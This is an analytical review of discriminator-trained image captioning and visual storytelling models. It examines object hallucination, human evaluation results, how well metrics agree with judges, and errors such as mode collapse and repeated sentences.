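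*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a partial exception. Its GAN did slightly better than likelihood training on one combined measure of quality and diversity, but the likelihood model's text appeared more diverse on another pair of measures. Work on language models still addresses the choice between temperature and training method, as in *Improving Diversity in Language Models: When Temperature Fails, Change the Loss* (2025).

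Luo and Shakhnarovich found that captioners trained on CIDEr had a worse balance of diversity and accuracy than those trained with cross-entropy at every temperature setting they tried, with both sampling and beam search.

### Objects that are not in the photo

Diversity statistics and n-gram scores don't directly measure whether a caption is true. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photo of a woman on the phone. One system captioned it "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. This caption had a CIDEr score of 87, while a correct caption scored 54.

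They therefore introduced a measure called CHAIR, which checks captions for 80 types of object. MSCOCO has outlines of these objects for each photo. An object counts as present if it has an outline or if any of the human captions mentions it, and a list of synonyms matches words such as "player" to "person". CHAIR gives two rates, the share of captions that name at least one absent object and the share of all object mentions that are wrong. If four captions name ten objects in total, and one of the captions names two absent objects, the first rate is 25% and the second is 20%.

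Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward. They also tested the adversarial captioner of Shetty and colleagues and its cross-entropy baseline. The table shows the share of captions that mention an object not in the image.

| Captioner | Cross-entropy | After further training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN, no attention | 17.7% | 17.7% | CIDEr |
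| FC, no attention | 15.4% | 14.4% | CIDEr |
| Att2In, attention | 10.8% | 12.2% | CIDEr |
| TopDown, attention | 8.4% | 13.6% | CIDEr |
| TopDown-BB, attention to detected regions | 8.3% | 10.4% | CIDEr |
| Shetty and colleagues | 10.7% | 8.2% | Discriminator |

CIDEr training increased the hallucination rate in all three captioners with attention, while the rate in the other two stayed the same or fell slightly. The share of wrong mentions rose in four of the five captioners. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise a wrong object enough, and the bench caption fits this explanation.

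*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) later reported similar increases in hallucination in two captioners, from 10.1% to 11.9% and from 9.1% to 9.6%. Hallucination was lower overall when the captioners also received a list of detected objects. With the list, CIDEr training reduced hallucination from 6.4% to 5.9% in one captioner but raised it from 7.1% to 7.8% in the other. The effect therefore depends on the captioner and on the information it receives about the photo.

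With the discriminator, hallucination fell from 10.7% to 8.2% of captions, even though CIDEr dropped from 100.4 to 79.3. Judged by CIDEr alone, the captions would seem much worse. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that people rarely mention absent objects, so an absent object helps the discriminator recognise a generated caption.

Part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. The share of object mentions that were wrong fell less steeply, from 7.7% to 6.5%. If captions with an absent object usually contain only one, these rates imply roughly 1.4 object mentions per caption before adversarial training and 1.3 after, which fits the lower SPICE score for objects. Fewer mentions would not explain the whole improvement, because a larger share of the mentions was also correct.

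The evidence comes from a single adversarial captioner. It used a stronger image network than the other systems, so its 8.2% does not show that it was better. The comparison with its own baseline is fairer, since both used the same image network. CHAIR also covers only the 80 object types, so a caption can have the wrong colour, number or action without being counted as an error.

### Judges that did not supply the reward

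Dai and colleagues also tested whether a generated caption was specific enough to identify its photo. They used the caption of each of 5,000 photos as a search query and ranked all 5,000 photos by how well they matched it. They did this once with their evaluator's scores and once with the probability that the generator would assign to the caption for each photo.

| Ranking based on | Captions from | Right photo first | Right photo in top ten |
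|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Cross-entropy | 5.1% | 29.3% |
| Evaluator | Adversarial | 14.3% | 55.8% |
| Generator's probabilities | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 39.9% |
| Generator's probabilities | Adversarial | 12.0% | 41.8% |

The first ranking is circular because the evaluator that produced it had also supplied the reward during training and guided the search for the final captions. A high result shows that the generator learned to write captions that this evaluator matches to the right photo, but not that anyone else could match them. Without the evaluator, the adversarial generator's lead in how often the right photo ranks first shrinks from 9.2 percentage points to 2.2. Even this ranking is not independent, because each generator scored its own captions.

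Scores from a second network can also be unreliable. Dai and colleagues trained another evaluator only on human captions and the output of the cross-entropy generator. This evaluator was not used to train the adversarial generator, yet on Flickr30k it gave the adversarial captions, which had a CIDEr score of 20.2, an average of 0.582 and human captions an average of 0.482. Two networks with the same design and similar training data can make the same mistakes.

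Luo ran a better-controlled test on captioners whose reward came partly from a retrieval network. The network used each caption to pick the right photo from a pair, and Luo repeated the test with a second retrieval network, trained separately. The two networks had very similar accuracy for all the captioners, so the improvement did not depend on quirks of the first network. Both networks had the same design, but people also found the right photo more easily with captions from the models trained on this reward.

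Dognin and colleagues objected to evaluating captions with a discriminator because the generator had been trained to raise the discriminator's score. They proposed using the semantic score instead, the measure of fit that had barely changed after CIDEr training. It uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method, to map photos and captions into a common space where matching pairs point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between a photo and a caption in this space. They fitted the model to MSCOCO and a second collection of photos to make it less dependent on MSCOCO's peculiarities.

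For one photo of a female tennis player, the five human captions scored between 0.146 and 0.251, and captions of unrelated photos scored close to zero. Changing "female" to "male" in one human caption lowered its score from 0.181 to 0.153. Replacing the player with a giraffe lowered it to 0.054.

Dognin and colleagues also assembled a test set of 269 photos that show objects outside their usual surroundings, each with five human-written captions. A captioner that has memorised which objects usually occur together should do badly on such photos. The table gives averages over four training runs.

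| Reward | CIDEr, MSCOCO | Semantic score, MSCOCO | CIDEr, unusual photos | Semantic score, unusual photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 101.6 | 0.186 | 42.2 | 0.118 |
| CIDEr | 116.1 | 0.184 | 45.0 | 0.117 |
| Discriminator | 97.5 | 0.190 | 41.0 | 0.124 |
| Discriminator and CIDEr | 111.1 | 0.192 | 45.8 | 0.122 |

The discriminator raised the semantic score on both sets. On MSCOCO the gain was consistent across runs but averaged only 0.004, a seventh of the drop in the tennis caption's score when "female" was changed to "male". The semantic score is also not completely independent of the discriminator's reward, because both come from models that learned to match captions with photos, partly from the same MSCOCO data.

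On the unusual photos, every captioner's CIDEr score fell by more than half. The semantic score is less trustworthy here because it rated human captions below machine captions. Dognin and colleagues think the human captions may contain words that were uncommon in the data used to fit the score. Attention in the generator made more difference than the reward. Without attention, the semantic score on these photos was 0.103 after cross-entropy training and 0.111 with the discriminator, while the cross-entropy captioner with attention scored 0.118.

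## What human judges preferred

Human judges usually preferred text from generators trained against a discriminator to text from generators trained with cross-entropy. The advantage was clear when judges chose the better caption overall, but not when they judged only correctness. AREL easily beat cross-entropy training in tests by Wang and colleagues. Its lead over an ordinary GAN was less certain, and it came third of four in a competition run by others. Ranking storytelling systems by METEOR score often gave nearly the opposite order to the judges' ranking.

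### Better captions, but not more correct ones

Dai and colleagues showed 30 people photos, each with two captions from different sources, and asked them to choose the better caption. The judges made about 3,000 choices between captions from the adversarial generator, the cross-entropy generator and people. They preferred the adversarial caption to the cross-entropy caption in 61% of cases. They preferred the adversarial caption to the human one in 24% of cases, and the cross-entropy caption to the human one in 9%.

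If each of the three pairings received about 1,000 choices, the 61% has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 1.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because each judge made about 100 choices, all influenced by that judge's taste. Even so, 61% is too far from 50% to be due to chance.

The comparisons with human captions suggest an even larger advantage. The odds of beating a human caption were 24 to 76 for the adversarial generator and 9 to 91 for the cross-entropy generator, or about 3.2 times as high for the adversarial one. If judges made every choice on a single scale of quality, the adversarial captions should have beaten the cross-entropy ones about 76% of the time. Perhaps stock phrases seemed worse to judges next to a human caption than next to another machine's.

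The judges did not have to say whether "better" meant more accurate, more specific or more natural. Part of the advantage may come from using the evaluator to help choose the final captions.

Shetty and colleagues had online workers compare two captions for each of 482 photos, one from the adversarial captioner and one from its cross-entropy baseline. Five workers judged which caption described the photo better in terms of correctness and relevance, or called the two equal. A verdict needed at least three votes.

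| Captions chosen by | Adversarial better | Adversarial worse | Equal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.9% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Sampling | 35.7% | 33.2% | 17.8% | 13.3% |

With beam search, the adversarial captioner led by 2.1 points in correctness, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points. The true effect could be a modest gain or a modest loss, though a loss of ten points or more is unlikely.

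With sampling, the adversarial captions scored 2.9 points lower on METEOR than the baseline's, yet the judges found them about as correct, so at least part of the drop must come from unusual wording. In Luo and Shakhnarovich's temperature experiment, a high temperature may lower METEOR by introducing actual mistakes, so a matching METEOR score does not show that their captions were as correct as the adversarial ones.

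### Ratings from one to five

Dognin and colleagues showed each worker a photo with three captions, one from cross-entropy training, one from CIDEr training and one from a GAN. The worker rated each caption from 1 to 5 and then picked the best. Five workers judged the captions for each photo. Every caption came from an ensemble of four separately trained models that average their word probabilities before choosing each word. The table gives the mean ratings on MSCOCO and the CIDEr and semantic scores of the same ensembles.

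| Training | Mean rating | CIDEr | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.222 | 105.8 | 0.189 |
| CIDEr reward | 3.297 | 118.9 | 0.186 |
| Discriminator | 3.398 | 102.6 | 0.195 |
| Discriminator and CIDEr | 3.442 | 115.1 | 0.194 |
| Discriminator in the style of Dai and colleagues | 3.286 | 109.8 | 0.193 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, soft | 3.138 | 100.1 | 0.191 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, straight-through with feature matching | 3.235 | 100.2 | 0.180 |

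Training with the discriminator and CIDEr together earned the highest rating, 0.22 points above cross-entropy training. That difference is equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a point. The combination also beat cross-entropy and CIDEr training when the workers picked the best caption by majority vote.

Judges rated captions from CIDEr training alone 0.08 points higher than those from cross-entropy training, even though the CIDEr captions used a smaller vocabulary. In the SPIDEr experiment, raters also preferred captions from models trained on automatic scores. Adding CIDEr to the discriminator's reward made captions less varied but did not noticeably lower their ratings.

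Using a discriminator did not guarantee a better rating. The simpler design of Dai and colleagues did about as well as CIDEr training, and the soft Gumbel version did worse than cross-entropy. Dognin and colleagues do not report standard errors for the ratings. Each worker saw only one GAN caption per task, so no worker compared the GANs side by side. Small differences between them, such as 3.398 against 3.442, may come from differences between workers or from chance.

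The advantage nearly disappeared on the photos of objects in unusual surroundings. The mean ratings were 3.065 for cross-entropy, 3.097 for CIDEr training and 3.107 for the discriminator with CIDEr. The 0.01 gap between the last two is too small to suggest that the discriminator helped more than CIDEr on scenes unlike the training data.

Dognin and colleagues also ran a Turing test, asking workers whether a person or a machine wrote each caption. The workers saw one caption at a time and knew that about half came from people. Five workers judged each caption, and a verdict needed four votes. The researchers conclude that their captions were good at fooling people, but the test included only GAN and human captions, so it can't show whether the discriminator was responsible.

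### Stories that passed as human

Wang and colleagues' Turing test is more informative because it included several storytelling systems. For each of 150 photo sequences from the VIST test set, they paired a human story with a machine story. Five workers judged each pair, shown in random order, and either picked the story they thought was human or answered "unsure". Each batch included an extra item to catch careless workers. "Win" in the table means a worker mistook the machine story for the human one.

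| Training | Win | Unsure | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | 38.4% | 7.4% | 54.2% |
| GAN | 34.3% | 5.2% | 60.5% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 22.4% | 5.9% | 71.7% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% | 5.9% | 80.3% |

Wang and colleagues write that AREL fooled nearly half of the workers (45.8%), but this figure combines the 38.4% of wins with the 7.4% of unsure answers, and workers who couldn't decide weren't quite fooled. AREL won 41% of the decided cases, whereas a perfect imitation would win half. With 750 judgments, the 15.8-point gap between its losses and wins is about 4.6 standard errors, so workers could still tell its stories from human ones more often than not.

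In one case that AREL lost, four of the five workers recognised the human story, whose writer had nicknamed a group of musicians the "very loud band". Wang and colleagues thought AREL's version lacked emotion and imagination.

Both adversarial methods clearly beat cross-entropy training. AREL led it by 16.0 points and the GAN by 11.9, each with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The two leads differ by only 4.1 points, so using any discriminator accounted for most of the improvement.

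For two win rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n independent judgments, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With proportions of 0.384 and 0.343 and n = 750, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. The gap of 4.1 points is 1.7 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

However, the 750 judgments were not independent. Five workers judged each story, and if one of them thought a human wrote it, the others were probably more likely to think so too. If ρ is the correlation between two workers' answers about the same story, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4ρ). A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 3.3 points, and a correlation of 0.7 raises it to 4.8, which is more than the gap. If both systems wrote about the same photos, and some photos were harder for both, that could offset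 some of this increase.

The result also depends on whether unsure answers count as successes. Wang and colleagues count them that way in their 45.8% figure, which widens AREL's lead to 6.3 points. That lead is about 2.5 standard errors if the judgments are independent and 1.8 if their correlation is 0.2. The Turing test therefore favours AREL over the GAN, but not firmly.

The judges saw no stories from the generators trained on METEOR or ROUGE-L, which produced gibberish. Judging by the printed examples, those stories would almost certainly have done badly. Without them, the test compares learned rewards with only two metric rewards, BLEU and CIDEr, which hardly changed the automatic scores.

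### Two machine stories side by side

Wang and colleagues' second test gives stronger evidence for AREL over the GAN. Workers compared two machine stories for the same photos, one of them from AREL, on relevance, expressiveness and concreteness. Five workers again judged each of 150 photo sequences. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers favouring AREL, followed by the share favouring the other system. The remaining answers were ties.

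| AREL against | Relevance | Expressiveness | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7% / 25.1% | 66.1% / 18.8% | 63.9% / 20.3% |
| BLEU reward | 55.8% / 27.9% | 59.1% / 26.4% | 60.1% / 26.3% |
| CIDEr reward | 56.1% / 28.2% | 59.1% / 26.6% | 59.5% / 24.6% |
| GAN | 52.9% / 35.8% | 48.5% / 32.2% | 49.8% / 35.8% |

AREL led the GAN by 14 to 17 points on each of the three criteria. The standard errors are between 3 and 3.5 points if the judgments are independent. Even if the correlation between workers were 0.7, which would raise the standard errors to about 6.5 points, each lead would still exceed two standard errors. A direct comparison can reveal a difference that a Turing test misses, because two stories can differ in quality even when both are recognisably artificial.

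The three criteria overlap, so the results on them are not three separate confirmations. The instructions defined relevance as describing the photos accurately and covering the main objects. They defined concreteness as describing what is in the photos instead of speaking in generalities, so a story that names the right objects does well on both.

"Expressiveness" is a misleading name for what the workers judged. The instructions defined it as coherence, correct grammar and meaning, lack of repetition and expressive style, but the form asked "Which story is more coherent?" AREL's lead on this measure shows that the workers found its stories more coherent, and is weaker evidence about whether the language was vivid.

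The two tests also give conflicting results for CIDEr training. Its stories did worst in the Turing test, well below those from cross-entropy training. But they lost to AREL by less than the cross-entropy stories did. On expressiveness, for example, CIDEr stories lost by 32.5 points and cross-entropy stories by 47.3. CIDEr training may have made the stories somewhat more coherent but easier to recognise as machine-written. This is a guess, because no worker compared CIDEr and cross-entropy stories directly.

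### The Visual Storytelling Challenge

Outside tests are valuable because researchers who test their own system choose the baselines and the questions. The organisers of a 2018 competition ran one, which they describe in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Storytelling* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2018). Four teams submitted stories for VIST photos. Online workers rated 200 stories on a five-point scale, marking how much they agreed with six statements about the story's focus, its coherence, whether they would share it, whether it seemed human-written, how well it reflected the photos, and its detail. The total score is the sum of the six average ratings.

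Modi and Parde matched the teams to their published systems. The AREL group entered as UCSB-NLP. The table includes METEOR scores on a newly collected test set.

| System | Coherent | Sounds human | Reflects the photos | Detailed | Total | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAC Net (late entry) | 3.524 | 3.589 | 3.236 | 3.323 | 20.295 | 30.66 |
| Contextualize, Show and Tell (winner) | 3.278 | 3.222 | 2.886 | 2.893 | 18.498 | 31.00 |
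| AREL | 3.065 | 3.029 | 3.032 | 2.867 | 17.995 | 31.70 |
| NLPSA501 | 2.870 | 2.870 | 3.072 | 2.881 | 17.574 | 31.84 |
| People | 3.975 | 4.003 | 3.965 | 3.857 | 23.596 | – |

AREL came third. The official winner, a conventional encoder-decoder without a discriminator, beat it on every criterion except how well the stories reflected the photos. Their totals differ by half a point, or 0.08 points per question, and the organisers do not report the uncertainty, so the two may have been about equally good. GLAC Net had a larger lead of 2.3 points and scored highest on all six criteria, but it could not win because it was entered late.

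Differences in design may explain some of this. As Modi and Parde describe it, GLAC Net gives its decoder both the current photo and a summary of the whole sequence, and carries the decoder's memory over from each sentence to the next. AREL writes and rewards each sentence separately. As one would expect from that difference, GLAC Net scored higher on coherence, with 3.524 against AREL's 3.065. But the competition compared complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the design or of AREL's reward.

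All the systems remained well below the human stories, which averaged 3.9 per question, compared with 3.4 for GLAC Net and 3.0 for AREL.

### AREL as a baseline in later studies

In *What Makes A Good Story?*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) compared AREL with their own system, ReCo-RL, which they trained on a composite of three hand-designed rewards. For each comparison, three workers judged each of 500 story pairs. The table gives the share of answers favoring ReCo-RL, followed by the share favoring its opponent.

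| ReCo-RL against | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | 62.2% / 27.6% | 58.7% / 31.3% | 58.6% / 32.4% |
| Own generator, cross-entropy | 64.1% / 27.0% | 57.7% / 34.3% | 61.0% / 30.5% |
| Own generator, BLEU reward | 74.5% / 17.6% | 72.3% / 18.9% | 71.5% / 19.5% |

AREL lost to ReCo-RL by about as much as Hu and colleagues' cross-entropy generator did, even though AREL had beaten its own cross-entropy baseline by 37 to 47 points. The most likely reason is that their generator was stronger than AREL's baseline. It uses a second recurrent network to plan each sentence in light of the previous ones. This indirect evidence suggests that a better generator design improved the stories about as much as AREL's learned reward did.

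Training on BLEU seems to have made the results worse, even though it raised BLEU-4 from 14.3 to 14.4. Wang and colleagues' judges had found BLEU training about equal to cross-entropy training in the Turing test.

Hu and colleagues also measured agreement among the workers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In the comparison with AREL it was between 0.68 and 0.78. If Wang and colleagues' workers agreed to a similar degree, their five judgments per story carried much less information than five independent ones. Hu and colleagues' criteria are no more exact than those in the AREL study. Their paper reports results for coherence, but the sample form in its appendix asks about relevance, expressiveness and concreteness.

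*Plot and Rework* (2021) introduced PR-VIST, a system that first plans a storyline as a chain of linked objects and events. For each of 250 photo sequences, five workers ranked the stories produced by four systems. If all four had been equally good, each would have averaged a rank of 2.5.

| System | Average rank (lower is better) | Ranked first | METEOR | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-VIST | 2.33 | 32.6% | 31.6 | 7.65 |
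| KG-Story | 2.49 | 25.1% | 32.2 | 9.93 |
| AREL | 2.57 | 20.6% | 35.4 | 14.4 |
| GLAC Net | 2.61 | 21.7% | 33.7 | 10.7 |

PR-VIST's lead over the others was statistically significant. AREL and GLAC Net were nearly tied here, although GLAC Net had been well ahead in the 2018 competition. PR-VIST had an advantage in this kind of test because it was trained partly on earlier rankings by online workers.

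KG-Story, which enriches stories with facts from a knowledge graph, provides less evidence about AREL than its place in this table suggests. *Knowledge-Enriched Visual Storytelling* (2019), which introduced KG-Story, names GLAC Net as the outside system in its ranking test. KG-Story ranked significantly better than GLAC Net with a knowledge graph and significantly worse without one. *Plot and Rework* describes the ranking data from that work as including AREL, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's account.

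*From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) describes systems that first caption each photo and then use a pre-trained language model to turn the captions into a story. Ten people ranked seven systems, including AREL, on five criteria for 60 photo sequences. One of the paper's own two systems came first on every criterion.

Each person ranked the stories for six sequences, and each sequence had only one human judge. This covers more photos but makes it impossible to measure whether people agree about the same story. The study also had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rank the same seven systems on 60 sequences. Their rankings were similar to the human ones, with the study's own systems again ranked highest. This supports the overall result, but language models may favour text written by other language models, and both winning systems are built on them.

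### How well scores agree with people

Dai and colleagues compared their judges' choices with automatic scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.14 for the learned evaluator, −0.25 for SPICE and −0.30 for CIDEr. Leaving ties aside, the learned evaluator agreed with the judges on 57% of pairs and CIDEr on 35%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

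CIDEr's result is much worse than the 72% that Vedantam and colleagues found for pairs of machine captions. The difference probably comes from the captions, because a score can work reasonably well within one style of text and fail when the styles differ. Dai and colleagues' judges usually preferred human captions to machine captions and adversarial captions to cross-entropy ones, but CIDEr tends to score cross-entropy captions higher than both human and adversarial ones.

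The evaluator's 0.14 is better but still weak. It agreed with the human judges on only 57% of pairs, so it is a poor guide to which of two captions a person would choose. The evaluator also helped select the adversarial captions in this test, so the test doesn't measure how well it would judge captions from an unrelated system.

Dognin and colleagues report that their semantic score correlates well with the mean ratings. Across the seven ensembles in the table above, the correlation is about 0.47, compared with 0.50 for CIDEr and 0.59 for METEOR. With so few systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These ratings therefore give no reason to trust the semantic score more than the older metrics.

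METEOR matched the judges' preferences less well on stories. On the new test set of the 2018 competition, its ranking of the four systems was the reverse of the judges'. On the public test set, the two rankings agreed on only one of the six pairs, AREL and NLPSA501. In *Plot and Rework*, they likewise agreed only on AREL and GLAC Net, which were almost tied. In the 2025 comparison, the system people ranked first for how well its stories fitted the photos scored 18.2 on METEOR, while AREL scored 35.2.

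AREL scored high on METEOR in all three comparisons, but human judges didn't rank it first in any of them. When Modi and Parde trained AREL and GLAC Net themselves, AREL also scored higher on all seven n-gram measures they computed, including 13.9 against 8.6 on BLEU-4, although the competition's judges preferred GLAC Net. These comparisons include too few systems to establish that METEOR always ranks stories in the opposite order from human judges.

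Wang and colleagues also argue that BLEU-3 and CIDEr correlate poorly with human judgment on stories. They gave each story 0.2 points for every worker who thought a human wrote it and 0.1 for every unsure answer, then compared the distribution of these totals with those of the automatic scores. The automatic scores cluster near zero, while the human scores are more spread out. However, this comparison does not measure correlation, because two scores can have different distributions and still rank stories in the same order. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the same conclusion. They collected ratings of human-written VIST stories and found a correlation of 0.08 between those ratings and BLEU.

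Newer scores don't match n-grams. *RoViST* (2022) proposes one for stories that measures fit with the photos, coherence and lack of repetition separately. The 2025 study used it to score AREL and GLAC Net. GLAC Net scored higher on coherence (68.6 to 57.9) and lack of repetition (95.1 to 83.4), but AREL scored higher on fit with the photos (67.2 to 63.4). The judges in the 2018 competition also preferred GLAC Net on coherence, but they preferred it on fit with the photos too.

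## Errors and exploits in text trained against a discriminator

Models trained against a discriminator produced text with many faults, but the evidence ties only a few of them to the reward. The clearest sign of an exploit is that one discriminator scored a set of generated captions above human captions, even though the generated ones matched the references poorly. In another experiment, training against a discriminator that judged one caption at a time shrank the model's vocabulary. AREL's stories often repeated sentences, but so did those of a similar system without a learned reward. Nobody has counted the errors that AREL's generator made before adversarial training.

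### Machine captions that outscored human ones

Dai and colleagues scored captions with two evaluators. One had been trained alternately with the adversarial generator, and the other was frozen and had been trained only against the cross-entropy generator. The table gives the average scores.

| Evaluator | Dataset | Human captions | Cross-entropy | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Flickr30k | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.582 |
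| Frozen | MSCOCO | 0.527 | 0.464 | 0.528 |
| Updated | Flickr30k | 0.464 | 0.439 | 0.456 |
| Updated | MSCOCO | 0.626 | 0.427 | 0.602 |

On Flickr30k, the frozen evaluator scored the adversarial captions 0.100 above the human ones, even though they were far worse descriptions as measured by CIDEr and SPICE. The adversarial generator had probably started to write a kind of sentence that the frozen evaluator had never learned to reject.

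This shows that the frozen evaluator could be fooled, but not that a generator learned to fool it, because the evaluator never supplied the reward. It was probably similar to one that did, though, because Dai and colleagues pre-trained the adversarial generator's evaluator with the same loss. They did not run a direct test, which would train a generator against the frozen evaluator for a long time and then ask people about the captions.

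The updated evaluator gave human captions the highest average score on both datasets, but their lead on Flickr30k was only 0.008. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 (a guess, since the paper gives no spread), the difference between two averages over the 1,000 test photos has a standard error of about 0.009, so the order could be chance. The lead of 0.024 on MSCOCO is less likely to be chance, because that test set has about 40,000 photos. The adversarial captions came second even though the updated evaluator also guided the search for them, which should have raised their scores.

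A small gap between the scores of human and generated captions is hard to interpret, because a generator that wrote exactly like people would earn the same scores as people. On Flickr30k, the poor CIDEr and SPICE results make that explanation implausible. More likely, the updated evaluator had not learned to recognise what was wrong with the captions. Updating the evaluator corrected the order of the average scores but did not make it reliable.

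Also, the frozen evaluator's mistake was large only on Flickr30k. On MSCOCO, it scored the two kinds of caption almost equally. Flickr30k has far fewer training photos, and an evaluator trained on fewer photos may be easier to fool.

### Judging one caption at a time

The table gives the full results of the smaller experiment in which Shetty and colleagues varied their discriminator.

| Training | Captions judged together | Feature matching | METEOR | Distinct word pairs | Vocabulary |
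|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | – | 24.7 | 0.44 | 1,367 |
| Adversarial | 1 | No | 17.9 | 0.40 | 812 |
| Adversarial | 5 | No | 19.7 | 0.52 | 1,810 |
| Adversarial | 5 | Yes | 20.7 | 0.59 | 2,547 |

The generator's vocabulary shrank by 40% when the discriminator scored captions one at a time. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, a common failure of GANs in which the generator produces only a few outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. If the generator finds one good caption for a photo, it can write that caption five times, and a discriminator that scores each copy separately cannot detect the repetition. An ideal discriminator would still lower the reward for a caption that had become too common, but a real one needs many updates to do so, and by then the generator may have switched to another caption.

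Mode collapse explains only part of the result. Safe, repetitive wording usually does well on METEOR, yet METEOR fell by 6.8 points. The captions had become less varied and also less like what people wrote about the photos, so some were probably wrong. Judging five captions together more than restored the diversity, but METEOR recovered less than half of its loss, even with feature matching. A stronger image network raised METEOR to 23.6, still 2.9 points below a cross-entropy generator with the same network.

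The reward is a plausible cause of the collapse here, because the cross-entropy generator provides a proper baseline. But the experiment did not test a single-caption discriminator with feature matching. Shetty and colleagues found training without feature matching unstable, so instability may have caused part of the collapse. The problem is also specific to this set-up rather than common to all single-caption discriminators, since the one Dognin and colleagues used did not shrink the vocabulary.

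Two other problems in the same study were not exploits by the generator. The generator ignored its random noise, but the loss does not reward a generator for using the noise. When the discriminator received soft word probabilities, it learned a shortcut that the generator could not have countered with any choice of words.

Adversarial training also produced new stock phrases. The cross-entropy generator's ten most common captions covered 302 of the 5,000 test photos, while the adversarial generator's ten most common covered 130. But the cross-entropy generator never produced six of the adversarial generator's ten. The adversarial generator described 16 photos with "a skateboarder is attempting to do a trick" and only 11, or about one in 450, with "a long long train on a steel track". The second caption is odd English, and it is probably a product of adversarial training, since the cross-entropy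 generator is the baseline for the same design.

### Captions and repeated sentences in AREL's stories

Modi and Parde counted errors in stories from three systems, of which only AREL used a discriminator. They trained AREL from its public code, using the SoftSign version that switches which network it trains every 50 iterations. They also trained GLAC Net, and took 1,010 stories from each of the two. They got another 1,938 stories from the developers of Contextualize, Show and Tell, the official winner of the 2018 competition.

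| System | Stories that repeat a sentence | Stories with isolated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| AREL | 19.70% | 29.01% |
| Contextualize, Show and Tell | 15.42% | 15.79% |
| GLAC Net | 2.08% | 0% |

An isolated description is a sentence that reads like a caption, such as "this is a picture of a woman". Modi and Parde define the error as a story in which most sentences start this way, but their examples contain only one or two such sentences out of five. The 29% of stories counted as having the error therefore probably includes some with only one. If every affected story had only one, isolated descriptions would make up about 6% of AREL's sentences.

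AREL's figures are higher than those of Contextualize, Show and Tell by 4.3 points for repetition and 13.2 points for isolated descriptions, or about three and eight standard errors respectively. These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of stories. But each figure comes from one trained model, and the systems differ in much more than the reward.

Modi and Parde cover other errors less systematically, because they drew them mainly from stories that scored below 25 on METEOR and give few rates. AREL followed "the streets were empty" with "the streets were full of people." One graduation story switches from "i" to "he". Three of the 1,010 stories had fewer than five sentences. Some bad stories still scored well. A wedding story that includes "this is a picture of a woman" and then says twice that the flowers were beautiful had a METEOR score of 34.0, close to AREL's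 average.

### Parallel decoding or the reward

Modi and Parde blame the repetition on parallel decoding. If two neighbouring photos show the same beach, AREL's decoder gets nearly the same input for each. It has no access to the first sentence when it generates the second, so the two are likely to be nearly the same.

Modi and Parde were surprised that *Contextualize, Show and Tell* (Gonzalez-Rico and Fuentes-Pineda, 2018) repeated itself so often, because they thought it wrote its sentences in sequence. It actually uses five independent decoders, each of which receives a summary of the whole photo sequence and the features of its own photo, but not the earlier sentences. Gonzalez-Rico and Fuentes-Pineda also report repetitive phrases, as well as the sentence "This is a picture of a store". So the two parallel systems repeated sentences often and the sequential one rarely, which fits the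 explanation better than Modi and Parde realised. The five decoders in *Contextualize, Show and Tell* also have separate weights, so the first can specialise in openings and the last in endings. That may be why it repeated itself somewhat less than AREL.

GLAC Net is a poor test of sequential writing, however, because it also suppresses repeated words directly. As Kim, Heo and colleagues (2018), in *GLAC Net*, explain, the system multiplies a word's probability by

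1 / (1 + k · count),

where count is how often the word has already occurred and k sets the strength, and then rescales the probabilities. With k = 1, a word used three times keeps a quarter of its probability before rescaling. Some function words are exempt. Kim and colleagues removed this step and the passing of memory between sentences in separate tests. Without the word penalty, METEOR fell from 30.1 to 28.2, and without the memory it rose slightly to 30.6. They do not report repetition rates for either version, so the 2.08% could come mostly from the penalty.

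Because of the penalty, the count also misses some repetition. GLAC Net wrote "the architecture was amazing" and then "the architecture was breathtaking", and in another story it moved from "the beach" to "the beaches". An exact comparison treats these as different sentences, but a reader would find them repetitive.

The other possible cause of the repetition is AREL's reward, which scores one sentence at a time and so does not penalise repetition within a story. This explains why AREL's training would leave repetition in place, but not why it would add any. The reward network can also discourage stock sentences indirectly. When the generator writes "we had a great time" far more often than people do across the whole dataset, the network can lower that sentence's reward everywhere.

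Parallel decoding is less likely to explain isolated descriptions, which existed before AREL. The first VIST system of Huang and colleagues, which had a single decoder and no discriminator, produced them with beam search. One of its stories includes "This is a picture of a beach" twice. Greedy decoding removed the phrase, but three consecutive sentences in the new story described the dog as excited, then enjoying the water, then happy. When Huang and colleagues prevented the system from using any content word more than once, METEOR rose from 27.8 to 30.1. Modi and Parde also print a story with two isolated descriptions, produced by a generator that Wang and colleagues had trained on BLEU. That generator shares AREL's design but not its reward.

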